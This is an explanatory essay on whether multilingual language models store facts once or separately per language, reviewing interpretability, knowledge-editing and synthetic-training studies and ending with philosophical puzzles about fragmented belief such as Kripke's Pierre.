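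Harrasse and colleagues then asked why models whose middle layers are shared across languages still do worse outside English. They trained a model further in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that promote words of the target language became stronger. They also found that the model's vocabulary often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the layers up to the third had to reassemble before they could do much else. Both findings fit the idea that the weak points are reading the input and wording the output. However, the models had at most 178 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), while the smallest Llama model in this section has about a billion.

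### A right answer lost on the way out

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examines facts about the world rather than opposites, which are a matter of vocabulary more than knowledge. Its test set, KLAR, contains 2,619 facts, each available in 17 languages. Each fact links a subject to an object through one of 20 relations, as "capital" links Canada to Ottawa.

Each question ends with "The answer is:", so the next words should be the answer. Wang and colleagues left out relations with several right answers, such as which countries border each other. They also judged the whole answer rather than only its first token. When they asked the model BLOOM in Chinese for the continent of Vinson Massif, it answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The two names begin with the same token in Chinese, so checking only the first token would have missed the error.

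Wang and colleagues tested two older models, LLaMA2-7B (89.7% English training text) and the much smaller BLOOM-560M (31.3%). For each pair of languages, they measured how much the facts a model got right in one language overlapped with those it got right in the other. For LLaMA2, the overlap was 89% between English and Spanish but 62% between English and Chinese. Chinese overlapped more with Japanese (71%) than with English. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, which would help if the difficulty lies in reading or writing names.

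Wang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see what happens between question and answer. This method converts the state after an earlier layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the network stopped there. The researchers recorded the right answer's rank at each layer, both in the question's language and in English.

In LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, the English answer and the answer in the language of the question both began to rise at around layer 12. At around layer 28, the English answer began to fall while the other kept rising. BLOOM showed the same two stages, beginning at layers 15 and 19.

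Wang and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between internal states from different languages, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. From about layer 9, the states for a question about a capital and a question about an official language became less similar. Questions about the capitals of two different countries stayed similar until about layer 12 in LLaMA2, then diverged too. Translations of the same question stayed close until about layer 28, with a peak similarity of around 0.8. The model thus seems to identify which relation the question is about, then find the answer, then produce a word in the right language.

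Wang and colleagues next examined facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. In the middle layers, the right answer rose in rank much as it did in successful cases. Its English form often ranked first, but a wrong answer in the other language ranked above it near the final layer. For example, LLaMA2 answered a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands with The Hague instead of Amsterdam. In Chinese, it gave Berlin instead of Bonn as the capital of West Germany, and Toronto instead of Ottawa as the capital of Canada.

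If the last layers cause the error, bypassing them should help. For each language, Wang and colleagues took 25 correctly answered questions per relation and fitted a simple linear function,

*f*(*h*) = *Ah* + *b*

which estimates the final state from the state *h* at a late layer (30 in LLaMA2 and 21 in BLOOM). They then used this shortcut in place of the remaining computation. The table compares its accuracy with that of other methods, as an average percentage across languages.

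| Method | LLaMA2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| Further training on 25 examples per relation and language | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Translating the top words at the shortcut's layer | 13.9 | 15.7 |

The shortcut is good evidence for the view because it adds almost no knowledge about particular countries or people. For the questions it corrected, the earlier state must already have contained enough information for the right answer. But the shortcut removed only about one in six of LLaMA2's errors and one in seven of BLOOM's. Many of the remaining errors may concern facts the models hadn't learned in any language, and others may come from misreading the question.

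The translation methods did badly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the translators. Short names are hard to translate without context, and the top token at a late layer may be only a fragment of a name. The right answer may therefore be present in a form that the network can use but people can't simply read off and translate.

The wrong answers also cast doubt on the view that the model has one shared store. If LLaMA2 had retrieved Ottawa and merely failed to write it in Chinese, we would expect a garbled form of Ottawa rather than Toronto. Toronto's Chinese name may be more common in the training text, making the model more likely to output it, which would be consistent with a single store. But the late layers may also have learned their own association between Canada and Toronto from Chinese text, in which case the model would have more than one store. We can't tell from the rankings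 which explanation is right.

### Correcting Italian answers with English activations

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for errors earlier in the network. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions in English and several other languages, and it answered each with a letter such as A or B. The letters were the same in every language, so the model hardly had to put its answers into words, and its errors had to come from somewhere else.

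They first measured whether the model represented each question in the way it represented the English version. Their measure, the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), compares a passage followed by each possible answer. Suppose the passage is "I am a cat" and the options are "Meow!" and "Woof!". If *P* is the passage, *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are different options and *S* is cosine similarity, the French question counts as aligned at a given layer if, for every such pair of options,

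*S*((*P* + *o*ᵢ) in English, (*P* + *o*ᵢ) in French) > *S*((*P* + *o*ᵢ) in English, (*P* + *o*ⱼ) in French)

To pass the basic test, an English sentence about a cat that meows must be closer in the model's representations to its French translation than to a French sentence about a cat that barks. The strict test also requires it to be closer to that translation than to an English sentence about a cat that barks, so that meaning outweighs language. At layer 14, for example, 92.9% of Hindi questions about story endings passed the basic test, but only 64.9% passed the strict one.

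Questions that the model got right in both languages were usually more aligned than those it got right only in English. This held in 30 of 33 comparisons across languages, tasks and measures of alignment, although only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. So the association is consistent but often weak, and it can't show whether poor alignment causes wrong answers.

To test that, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on 148 reading comprehension questions that Llama got right in English and wrong in Italian. For each question, they copied the model's internal state for the next-to-last token at one layer of the English run into the same point in the Italian run, then let the remaining layers produce an answer. Doing this at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the Italian answers.

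The English state might correct some of these failures just by carrying the right answer letter, such as "B". To test this, the researchers repeated the procedure with states from unrelated English questions that had the same right letter. At layer 14, these states corrected about 28% of the failures, so those corrections required only the letter. States from the matching questions corrected another 41.2 percentage points, which depended on the content of the question.

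Patching the next-to-last token in the late layers had little effect because earlier layers had already determined the Italian run's answer. Patching the last token in the final layer corrected nearly all the errors, but only because it effectively replaced the Italian run's output with the English run's.

These results locate many of the errors in *R*ₗ, the stage that turns Italian text into an internal state. They also show that the later layers of an Italian run can use a state built from English text, which would be surprising if the two languages had separate machinery. However, the tasks concern passages, stories and everyday causes, so the experiment provides little evidence about stored facts. The English state may also contain an answer that the model had already computed in the English run. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Ravisankar and colleagues therefore did not show that the failed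 run already contained the right answer.

### How close the shared space is to English

A shared space can still favor one language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* examined 720 sentences written by each of four open models, using the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words Gemma-2-27B wrote, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Aya was trained on 23 languages, more than any of the others. When Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared inside the network before the French words did. This did not happen for grammatical words such as "du".

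The logit lens can describe a model's internal state only with words from the model's vocabulary. A language-neutral idea of water would therefore look like whichever word for water lies closest to it, and in a model trained mostly on English that may well be the English one. The same researchers have better evidence from *steering*, in which they added a pattern for a topic to the model's internal state to make it write about that topic. Patterns taken from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the model's internal space were language-neutral, patterns from any language should work about equally well. Patterns for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, but part of each was specific to its language.

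Other studies also found a bias toward English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, as if English were the default output. In LLaMA2, Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in the middle and upper layers, whatever the language of the question. But in BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages, they found a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. These results, along with the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English, suggest that the training data determine how strongly the shared space is biased toward English, and that languages can share a space without English.

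The lean toward English doesn't refute the view, because a single store of facts in an English-like form would still be a single store. It does suggest that facts learned in English may be easier to access from other languages than the reverse. If all languages share the same facts, English questions should also reach facts that a model learned in German. In the Korneuburg example, however, GPT-3.5 used a fact in German that it did not use in English. Wang and colleagues' study of errors doesn't test this, because it starts from facts that the model got right in English. The patching experiment doesn't test it either, because it copies English states into other languages and not the reverse. Ravisankar and colleagues themselves warn that steering a model toward English representations might erase valuable local knowledge.

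### Shared concepts and shared facts

Even a perfectly language-neutral space would not show that a model stores each fact only once. The experiment on opposites is evidence for shared concepts, but the opposite of "small" appears in the training text of every major language, so the experiment can't show whether Claude could use a fact learned only from French text when answering in Chinese.

KLAR comes closer, because it is about facts. But the logit lens shows the form in which an answer appears, not where it came from. If a model had learned Canada's capital twice, once from English text and once from Chinese, both memories could activate the same features for Ottawa in the middle layers, and Wang and colleagues would get the same measurements as if there were only one memory.

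To tell whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each language, researchers have to change the fact in one language and see whether the answer changes in the others, as they do in knowledge editing. Testing facts that appear in only one language would also help, but KLAR's national capitals are unsuitable because they appear in many.

### Whether sharing survives longer problems

Most of these experiments used short, easy prompts, partly because the work is slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. A model might use shared features to recall a capital and still reason differently in each language on problems that take several steps.

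In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this with 250 grade-school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each of five small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), they kept only the problems the model solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model. The models wrote out their reasoning in the language of the problem, and the researchers then replayed each solution and recorded the model's internal states.

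To find features, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each internal state as a combination of at most 128 active features from a much larger set. They then compared solutions to the same problem in two languages, at points the same distance from the end, and proceeded as follows:

1. They found the features that were active in both solutions.
2. In the run for one language, they replaced the values of these features with the values from the other language.
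3. They measured how far this shifted the model's prediction of the next token, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence).
4. They subtracted the shift from a comparison within one language, and divided by the number of features they had swapped.

The result is (*KL*_cross − *KL*_same) / *n*, where *n* is the average number of shared features. A lower result means that swapping features between languages disrupts the model less.

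The proportion of active features that were the same in two languages varied greatly among the five models. It was 87–96% in Gemma-3-4B, 1–17% in Phi-3-mini and 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the latest. All five models are small and fairly similar in size, so these differences probably come more from design or training than from scale.

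Features can be geometrically similar across languages without being interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, which they rewarded for using similar features whenever the problem was the same. This made the features more similar across languages in nearly every layer of every model, but it didn't always make swaps less disruptive. Swaps became less disruptive in all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but more disruptive in all 16 tested in Gemma. Llama had the largest increase in similarity of any model, yet its swaps became less disruptive in only 7 of 17 layers.

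This is a problem for the evidence from cosine similarity, including the similarity of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues found in LLaMA2. It also matters for attempts to repair a model's reasoning. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) describes a method that compares correct reasoning in one language with failed reasoning in another, picks out the features that matter and uses them to steer the model. The method depends on those features having a similar effect in both languages.

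Still, in 86% of checks, swapping in features from the same problem in another language disturbed the model less than swapping in features from a different problem. Some of what the languages share must therefore concern the problem's content. The experiment measured changes in the next token, not the final answer, so a disruptive swap may not have led to a wrong solution.

Llama's 4–6% may understate how much the languages share. Bogdanov and Huang required the same feature to be active at matching points in two solutions, and a French solution may reach a given step earlier or later than a Russian one. Harrasse and colleagues counted a feature as multilingual if it was active in several languages at any time, which may partly explain why they found multilingual middle layers in an even smaller Llama model. Even so, Llama solved these 60 problems correctly in six languages while sharing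 few of its measured features between them, so a model's answers can agree perfectly without much sign of shared processing.

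## The case that matching answers can come from separate stores

Some researchers argue that agreement between languages doesn't establish a unified world model, because a model that learned a fact separately in two languages can give the same answers as one that learned it once. They can accept the evidence for shared circuits and still doubt that a model uses a single stored link from Canada to its capital, Ottawa, in every language.

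Separate stores can easily produce high consistency scores. Suppose a model has one store for English and another for Chinese, and each contains the right answer to 95% of the questions on a test. Each store fails on 5% of the questions, so the answers must match on at least 90%, even if nothing connects the two stores.

### Editing a fact in one language

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, use knowledge editing to test whether a model has one copy of a fact or two. Suppose a model correctly completes "The birth city of Alan Turing is" with London in both English and Hebrew. The researchers change its weights so that the English prompt produces a wrong city, say Paris, and then ask again in Hebrew. If the Hebrew answer is now Paris too, both languages seem to rely on the same stored fact. If it is still London, the Hebrew answer must come from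 something the edit did not change. In their illustration, the edit to Turing's birthplace carries over to the other language, but an edit to the sport that Lionel Messi plays does not, even though the model originally answers correctly in both languages.

They mainly use MEMIT, which changes weights in several middle layers. It treats these layers as a memory in which the internal state produced by a name is a key, and the facts about the named thing are the values stored under it. Two other editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87 between methods.

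Ifergan and colleagues define one measure for consistency and another for sharing. Let *K*(*a*) be the set of facts that a model gets right in language *a*. Consistency from language *a* to language *b* is the share of those facts that it also gets right in *b*:

*C*(*a*, *b*) = |*K*(*a*) ∩ *K*(*b*)| / |*K*(*a*)|

For sharing, let *E*(*a*) be the set of facts successfully edited in language *a*, and *E*(*a*, *b*) the ones among them for which the new, false answer also appears in *b*. Then

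*S*(*a*, *b*) = |*E*(*a*, *b*)| / |*E*(*a*)|

*C* counts only right answers, so it excludes errors that are the same across languages. Both measures can also depend on which language is the starting point. A model may correctly answer in English most of the questions it gets right in Russian, but not the reverse.

The test set contains about 35,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, in 13 languages and seven scripts, with three phrasings of each type of fact per language. The researchers tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each: BLOOM, designed to be multilingual; Qwen, designed for Chinese and English; and Llama-2 and Mistral, designed mainly for English. On average, the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% across all 13.

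These figures suggest that models would know much more in each language if they shared everything. Ifergan and colleagues put the possible gain at up to 150% in the abstract and 53% in the body, in both the 2024 preprint and the published version. Going from 27.6% to 42.5% is a gain of 54%, so the figure in the body is right apart from rounding. The abstract seems to give the new level as a percentage of the old one. Even 54% may be too high, because some of the extra successes are probably lucky guesses. A fact counts as known if any of the three phrasings gets the right answer, so a model has 39 chances across 13 languages and only three in its best one.

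### High agreement, few shared edits

The table shows results for Mistral. The last column gives the share of edits that carried over to phrasings in the language of the edit, which indicates how well the editing worked.

| From → to | Known facts also known in the second language (%) | Edits that carry over to the second language (%) | Edits that carry over within the first language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
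| English → French | 50 | 40 | 57 |
| Russian → Ukrainian | 41 | 45 | 51 |
| Russian → English | 70 | 31 | 51 |
| English → Russian | 18 | 15 | 57 |
| Chinese → Japanese | 41 | 2 | 38 |
| Hebrew → Arabic | 75 | 3 | 23 |

The first two columns of figures don't rise and fall together, so agreement between languages is a poor guide to whether they share stored facts. Of the facts Mistral could recall in Hebrew, it could also recall 75% in Arabic, but only 3% of edits made in Hebrew carried over to Arabic. Answers in Russian agreed more with those in English than with those in Ukrainian, yet edits made in Russian carried over more often to Ukrainian, which also uses the Cyrillic script.

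In the other models too, edits mostly spread among languages with the same script, and the patterns of sharing were fairly similar whichever languages a model was designed for. BLOOM had the highest averages for pairs of languages with different scripts, at 36% for consistency but only 8.4% for sharing. In Qwen, which was designed specifically for Chinese and English, only 2% of edits passed between the two in either direction. Further training in Hebrew raised the share of Mistral's Hebrew edits that reached English from 2% to only 10%.

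Mistral's Hebrew results also suggest how answers in two languages can often match without coming from a shared store. The model got only 4% of the facts right in Hebrew. These were probably among the most famous or the easiest to guess, so it isn't surprising that it got most of them right in Arabic too. "Football", for example, is a good guess for almost any athlete whose sport the model hasn't learned.

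Low figures for sharing also need careful interpretation. English edits reached Russian only 15% of the time, but before the edits Mistral could retrieve in Russian only 18% of the facts it could retrieve in English. If a Russian question can't retrieve the original fact, we would not expect it to retrieve the edited one. English and Russian may therefore share most of the facts that Mistral can retrieve in both languages. The evidence for separate stores is much stronger for Hebrew and Arabic, where agreement was high but edits still failed to spread.

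### Does a failed edit prove separate storage?

Only 23% of Mistral's Hebrew edits carried over to other phrasings in Hebrew. It is more plausible that these edits were often too narrow than that Mistral has a separate store for each way of asking a question in Hebrew. But narrow edits can't explain the whole difference between languages. Chinese edits carried over to 38% of Chinese phrasings but only 2% of Japanese ones, so changing the language was a large additional obstacle.

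That obstacle need not be a second copy of the fact, as a simplified version of the editing method shows. Let *W* be the weights of one layer, *k* the key for Turing's name in English, and *v* the value that would produce the false answer. The smallest change to *W* that files *v* under *k* is

Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / ‖*k*‖²

If the Hebrew spelling of the name produces a key *k*′ of the same length, the edit changes the layer's Hebrew output by

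Δ*Wk*′ = (*v* − *Wk*) cos(*k*, *k*′)

With a cosine similarity of 0.2 between the two keys, the English edit has only a fifth of its intended effect in Hebrew, which is probably too little to change the answer. This could happen even if the model originally had one copy of the fact. That copy might respond only to what the two keys have in common, or be in a later layer, where the English and Hebrew states have become more alike. MEMIT is more elaborate, but it also stores the new answer under a key taken from one language. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed sharing elsewhere in the network, since they mostly changed middle layers. They also acknowledge that there may be several ways to change an answer.

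Edits that spread between languages are ambiguous evidence too. "Alan Turing" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the keys will be similar and the answer will consist of the same tokens. An edit could spread from English to French for this reason alone. Ifergan and colleagues themselves suspect that the way models split words into tokens explains much of the grouping by script.

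Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, draw a stronger conclusion from newer models. Most test sets for multilingual editing are translated from English, so the team wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese first, many about Chinese history and culture, and then produced English versions. After 1,000 Chinese edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave 63% of the intended answer tokens in Chinese and 20% in English. After 1,000 English edits, it gave 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

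The 44% probably doesn't reflect substantial transfer. Another editing method, PMET, scored 42 to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited in, apparently because its edits had little effect. The model seems to get these scores without any successful edit, just by matching a few tokens. If so, almost nothing passed between Chinese and English in either direction.

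Hu and colleagues also compared the changes to the weights. The changes for Chinese and English were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.04), and editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. They suggest that the model stores its knowledge of the two languages in "disjoint subspaces". However, they measured what MEMIT wrote into the model, not what the model had learned in training. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and a method that stores each answer under its own key will tend to produce changes that add up. A useful comparison would be to edit a fact through two English phrasings. If those changes were also nearly perpendicular, the Chinese and English result would be little evidence that the model stores the two languages separately.

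Elsewhere, Hu and colleagues describe the lack of transfer as a property of the editing mechanism, which their evidence supports better. Editing can also severely damage a model. After 1,000 Chinese edits with a method called AlphaEdit, Llama 3 scored under 5% even on unrelated questions. *MLaKE*, another benchmark for multilingual editing, attributes poor transfer to distinct parameters for different languages, but the editing method could also be the cause. Edits that fail to transfer make separate storage more likely, especially where the model's original answers agreed, but they don't prove it.

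### Two names for one city

If the Hebrew and English names for Turing produce very different internal states, the problem may be in recognizing who the question is about. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) test this in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* Like Ohmer and colleagues, they start from Frege, and they reason that replacing one name with another for the same thing should not change the answer.

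The test takes an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaces only "Paris" with its Arabic or Tamil name, and compares the model's most likely next words for each version. Since the rest of the sentence stays in English, the model doesn't have to interpret an instruction or write an answer in Arabic or Tamil. This avoids two common causes of inconsistency, though sentences that mix scripts are unusual and may cause errors for that reason alone. The test also counts matching wrong answers as consistent.

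Ai and colleagues ran the test with names from 52 languages on several families of models. Predictions changed more when the name came from a language unlike English. A different script had the largest effect in Llama 3 and the older XLM-R, and a smaller one in mT5 and mT0, which have separate components for reading and writing text. As a baseline, the researchers deleted the name. For names in languages such as Arabic and Tamil, predictions were often about as far from the all-English run as when there was no name. In those cases, the models seem to have made little use of the fact that the foreign name and "Paris" refer to the same city.

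This gives some support to the key-based explanation of failed edits. An edit stored under the English name won't change the answer to an Arabic question if the Arabic name doesn't lead the model to the same place. The finding also counts against a unified world model, because a model that doesn't connect the two names would lack shared concepts, as well as shared facts, for some of the things it talks about.

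XLM-V, a model similar to XLM-R but with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, was slightly more consistent, although a larger vocabulary reduces the overlap between languages. Its internal states were less aligned than XLM-R's in the early layers but more aligned in the late ones. Ai and colleagues conclude that a shared script helps but isn't necessary. They also copied the activity of selected neurons from the all-English run into the mixed one. This raised consistency in the larger versions of XLM-R and mT0 and the smaller version of Llama 3, but not in the other versions. The neurons they chose therefore cause only part of the inconsistency, and only in some models.

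### How separate representations form

In experiments on existing models, researchers generally don't know how often each fact appeared in training, or in which languages. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* by inventing all the data. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, made up a population (of 1,000 people, for example) and assigned each person a year and city of birth and of death. They described these facts in two invented languages, each a set of sentence templates made from random tokens. The two languages share only the names, cities and years.

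Blum and colleagues trained tiny models, with about 2 million parameters, on most events in only one language and on a chosen proportion, between 0 and 30%, in both. They call the people in the events shown in both languages "celebrities". They kept the total amount of training text constant, and held back some templates to check that a model had learned a fact rather than a particular sentence. Then they tested the model on each single-language event in the other language.

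Nearly all the models answered new phrasings in the original language almost perfectly. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100% and rose with the share of celebrities. A model transferred its knowledge perfectly when that share was 30%, but poorly when it was 8%.

Blum and colleagues traced this difference to an early phase of training by comparing the two models' internal states at successive points. At first, both models grouped questions by type, so all questions about cities had similar states. Soon afterwards, the 8% model's states began to separate by language. Before long, a first-language description of someone who died in Bern produced a state closer to that for a first-language description of someone who died in Stuttgart than to that for a second-language description of someone who died in Bern. The 30% model instead grouped questions by answer, whatever the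 language. Later training only strengthened these patterns.

For these comparisons, Blum and colleagues used examples from training, including facts that the models had seen in both languages. The 8% model could therefore give the same correct answer in each language while representing the two questions quite differently. Both models would have scored high on a consistency test limited to celebrities, but testing the other facts reveals the difference between them.

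More surprisingly, models also transferred some knowledge when there were no celebrities. In the other language, they got 99% of birth years right (guessing among 20 options would give roughly 5%), 55% of death years (roughly 3% among 30), and about 9% of cities (roughly 1% among 100). The models could use the people's names, which were the same in both languages, but this doesn't explain why years transferred so much better than cities.

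Blum and colleagues' explanation is that the language of a sentence can be a clue to the answer. Early in training, a model hasn't learned anything about individual people, so it reduces its errors with crude patterns. If Bern appears more often in the first language, "Bern" is a better guess for sentences in that language. To use this pattern, the model has to represent the language in its internal states. When it later learns where a particular person was born, it may attach the fact to the name and language together instead of to the name alone. A question in the other language would then fail to retrieve it.

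How useful the clue is depends on the *mutual information* between the language *L* and the answer *A*:

*I*(*L*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*l*, *a*) log [*p*(*l*, *a*) / (*p*(*l*) *p*(*a*))]

This is zero if every answer is equally common in both languages, and grows as answers are split more unevenly between them. A rough calculation shows why cities would be worse than years. With 1,000 people, each of the 100 cities is the birthplace of about ten, while each of the 20 birth years has about 50. If the language describing each birth is chosen at random, the split between languages will typically differ from 50–50 by about 16 percentage points for a city but only 7 for a year, so language is a better clue to a person's birth city than to their birth year.

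Cities might also be harder because there are more of them, so Blum and colleagues tested the explanation by adding new people to the data. One version made each answer equally common in the two languages, and another made the existing imbalances worse. The number of facts in both languages stayed the same, but models trained on the more imbalanced data transferred least.

A clue also has to be easy to detect. In the original setup, almost every token revealed the language. Transfer improved when the researchers split the text into single letters, which both languages shared. It was worse when they wrote one language in capitals and the other in lower case, so that the letters revealed the language again, than when both were in lower case. When no single token revealed the language, using more templates also improved transfer, because the model struggled to work out which templates belonged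 together. Ten times as many events or ten times as much training did not help.

The same effect appeared in a much simpler system, a logistic regression with one input for each person and one for the language. The person inputs alone were enough to predict every answer. When the researchers weakened the language input, accuracy on the training data stayed at 100%, while accuracy on new combinations of person and language rose toward 100%. So a misleading input can prevent generalization even when the other inputs are sufficient.

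These findings could explain the effect of script in real models. The language of a sentence in Hebrew letters is easy to detect, and Hebrew text presumably mentions Israeli cities more often than English text does, so both conditions for separation are present. English and Indonesian are unrelated, but they share an alphabet and many words, which makes the language harder to detect.

The invented languages have no grammar, and a model with 2 million parameters may not behave like one with billions. Blum and colleagues therefore looked for the same relationship in Gemma-2-2B, using facts that appear in Wikipedia in only one of twelve languages. They calculated a unification score, which compares the similarity of a fact's representations across languages with their similarity within one language. In the tiny models, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. It predicted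 transfer much less well in Gemma. Given one fact that transferred and one that didn't, the score was higher for the one that transferred about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Facts also transferred better between languages that share more vocabulary (a correlation of 0.41), in line with earlier work by Qi and colleagues. The mechanism therefore probably operates in real models, but other causes matter too.

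### A mixture of mechanisms

The evidence so far points to something between one shared store and a separate store for each language. Mistral seems to share many facts between English and French but very few between Hebrew and Arabic. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of unevenness is typical. They distinguish three varieties of understanding. Conceptual understanding means having one feature for the many ways a thing can appear. Understanding the state of the world means connecting such features into facts. Principled understanding means having a general procedure that covers many facts, such as a method for addition instead of a memorized table.

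Beckmann and Queloz find evidence for all three in language models, but argue that these mechanisms operate alongside memorized text and shallow rules of thumb. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways. Words like "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, including football, while the name strongly favors basketball, and the combination produces the answer. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

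This account helps explain the Messi example. An edit may change what the model associates with Messi's name in one language, while other pathways still lead it toward football. The answer could then stay the same because of a rule of thumb about athletes. In that case, it would not be accurate to say that the model stores either one shared fact or two separate ones.

Beckmann and Queloz also cite work that separates weights useful for many kinds of input from specialized weights that matter only in specific cases. Removing the specialized weights greatly reduced a model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer from a supplied passage. The work did not compare languages, but if factual recall depends on specialized weights, a model could use the same weights to reason in every language and still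 store several copies of its facts.

A model's better mechanisms don't always determine its answer. In tests of formal logic, researchers found a circuit that correctly tracks whether an argument is valid. Yet models were less likely to accept valid arguments with implausible premises, because other mechanisms responded to the content. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good behavior alone can't justify attributing understanding to a model, and that one has to ask which mechanisms produced a particular answer. People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They see no comparable drive toward simplicity in language models, so they see less reason to trust the models.

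This argument counts against treating a high consistency score as proof of understanding. It less clearly counts against a model that merely has two copies of a fact, because a second copy is not the same as a shallow rule of thumb. The English and Chinese copies of "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" might both connect to rich concepts of Canada and of capitals, and both support sensible conclusions about where to find the parliament. Having two copies mainly causes problems when the world changes. If a model learns from further training on English text that Britain has a new prime minister, it may still name the old one in Chinese.

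## The case that understanding does not require a unified mind

People also fail to use what they know. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power. The friend decided to check email instead, and remembered only after pressing the computer's power switch that it needed electricity too. It would be absurd to conclude that the friend didn't understand power cuts.

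Some philosophers think such cases are normal because human beliefs are fragmented into separate bodies of information. If they are right, and people nonetheless understand the world, then different answers in English and Chinese are not enough to show that a language model lacks understanding. This argument applies only to the extent that models are inconsistent in the way people are, and it doesn't show that any model understands the world.

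### Pierre and the two Londons

The best-known person to contradict himself across languages is Pierre, a fictional character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke in 1979. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, quotes the story at length before offering a partial diagnosis. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears that London is beautiful and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbors without translating it, and comes to say "London is not pretty". He doesn't realize that this is the city he heard about in France, so he still agrees with the French sentence.

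Two principles turn the story into a puzzle. People who sincerely agree with a sentence believe what it says, and a true sentence stays true in translation. Together, these principles imply that Pierre believes London is pretty and also believes that it is not. Yet Pierre may be a leading logician who would never tolerate a contradiction. Logic alone can't reveal his mistake, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

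Lewis argues that Pierre's beliefs are consistent with each other, and he describes a possible world in which all of them are true. In that world, Bristol has become beautiful and taken a new name, which the French translate as "Londres", while London has decayed into slums. Pierre's French belief is about whatever city plays one role in his thinking, and his English belief is about whatever city plays another. He doesn't know that a single city plays both roles.

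So a competent bilingual can understand a question and its translation, make no error in reasoning, and still give them opposite answers. This refutes the simple claim that anyone who understands two equivalent questions will answer them alike, but not the more careful premise in Ohmer and colleagues' Fregean argument, which applies only to people who know the questions are equivalent. Pierre also doesn't fully grasp the facts, since he is wrong about where he lives.

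The puzzle doesn't need two languages either. In another of Kripke's examples, a man hears of a pianist named Paderewski and a statesman named Paderewski, and wrongly assumes they are different people. He agrees that Paderewski had musical talent and also that Paderewski had none. Nagasawa (2008), in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*, concludes from this case that translation is irrelevant to the puzzle. GPT-3.5 was likewise inconsistent between English paraphrases.

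Such confusions may be common. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, point out that a child who hears coyotes at night and later sees them has to work out whether they are the same kind of animal. They recommend counting the separate representations in a mind instead of asking whether Pierre has "the" belief that London is pretty. But they think language models represent nothing, because the models don't treat text as caused by a world outside them.

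### One street, one railway and two maps

Pierre's excuse is ignorance. Lewis's own example has no such excuse. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reported that he had once believed three things about the town of Princeton:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The railway runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis used "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs are true, the street and the railway differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the third is false. He had the information he needed to notice this.

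Egan describes how a person with these beliefs might behave. On Nassau Street, Lewis points across the street when someone asks him the way north. On the train, he points along the track. In either place, he expects the other route to run parallel to the one he is on. Philosophers often represent all of a person's beliefs as one set of possible worlds, the ones they have not ruled out. For Lewis that set would be empty, because no possible town fits all three beliefs.

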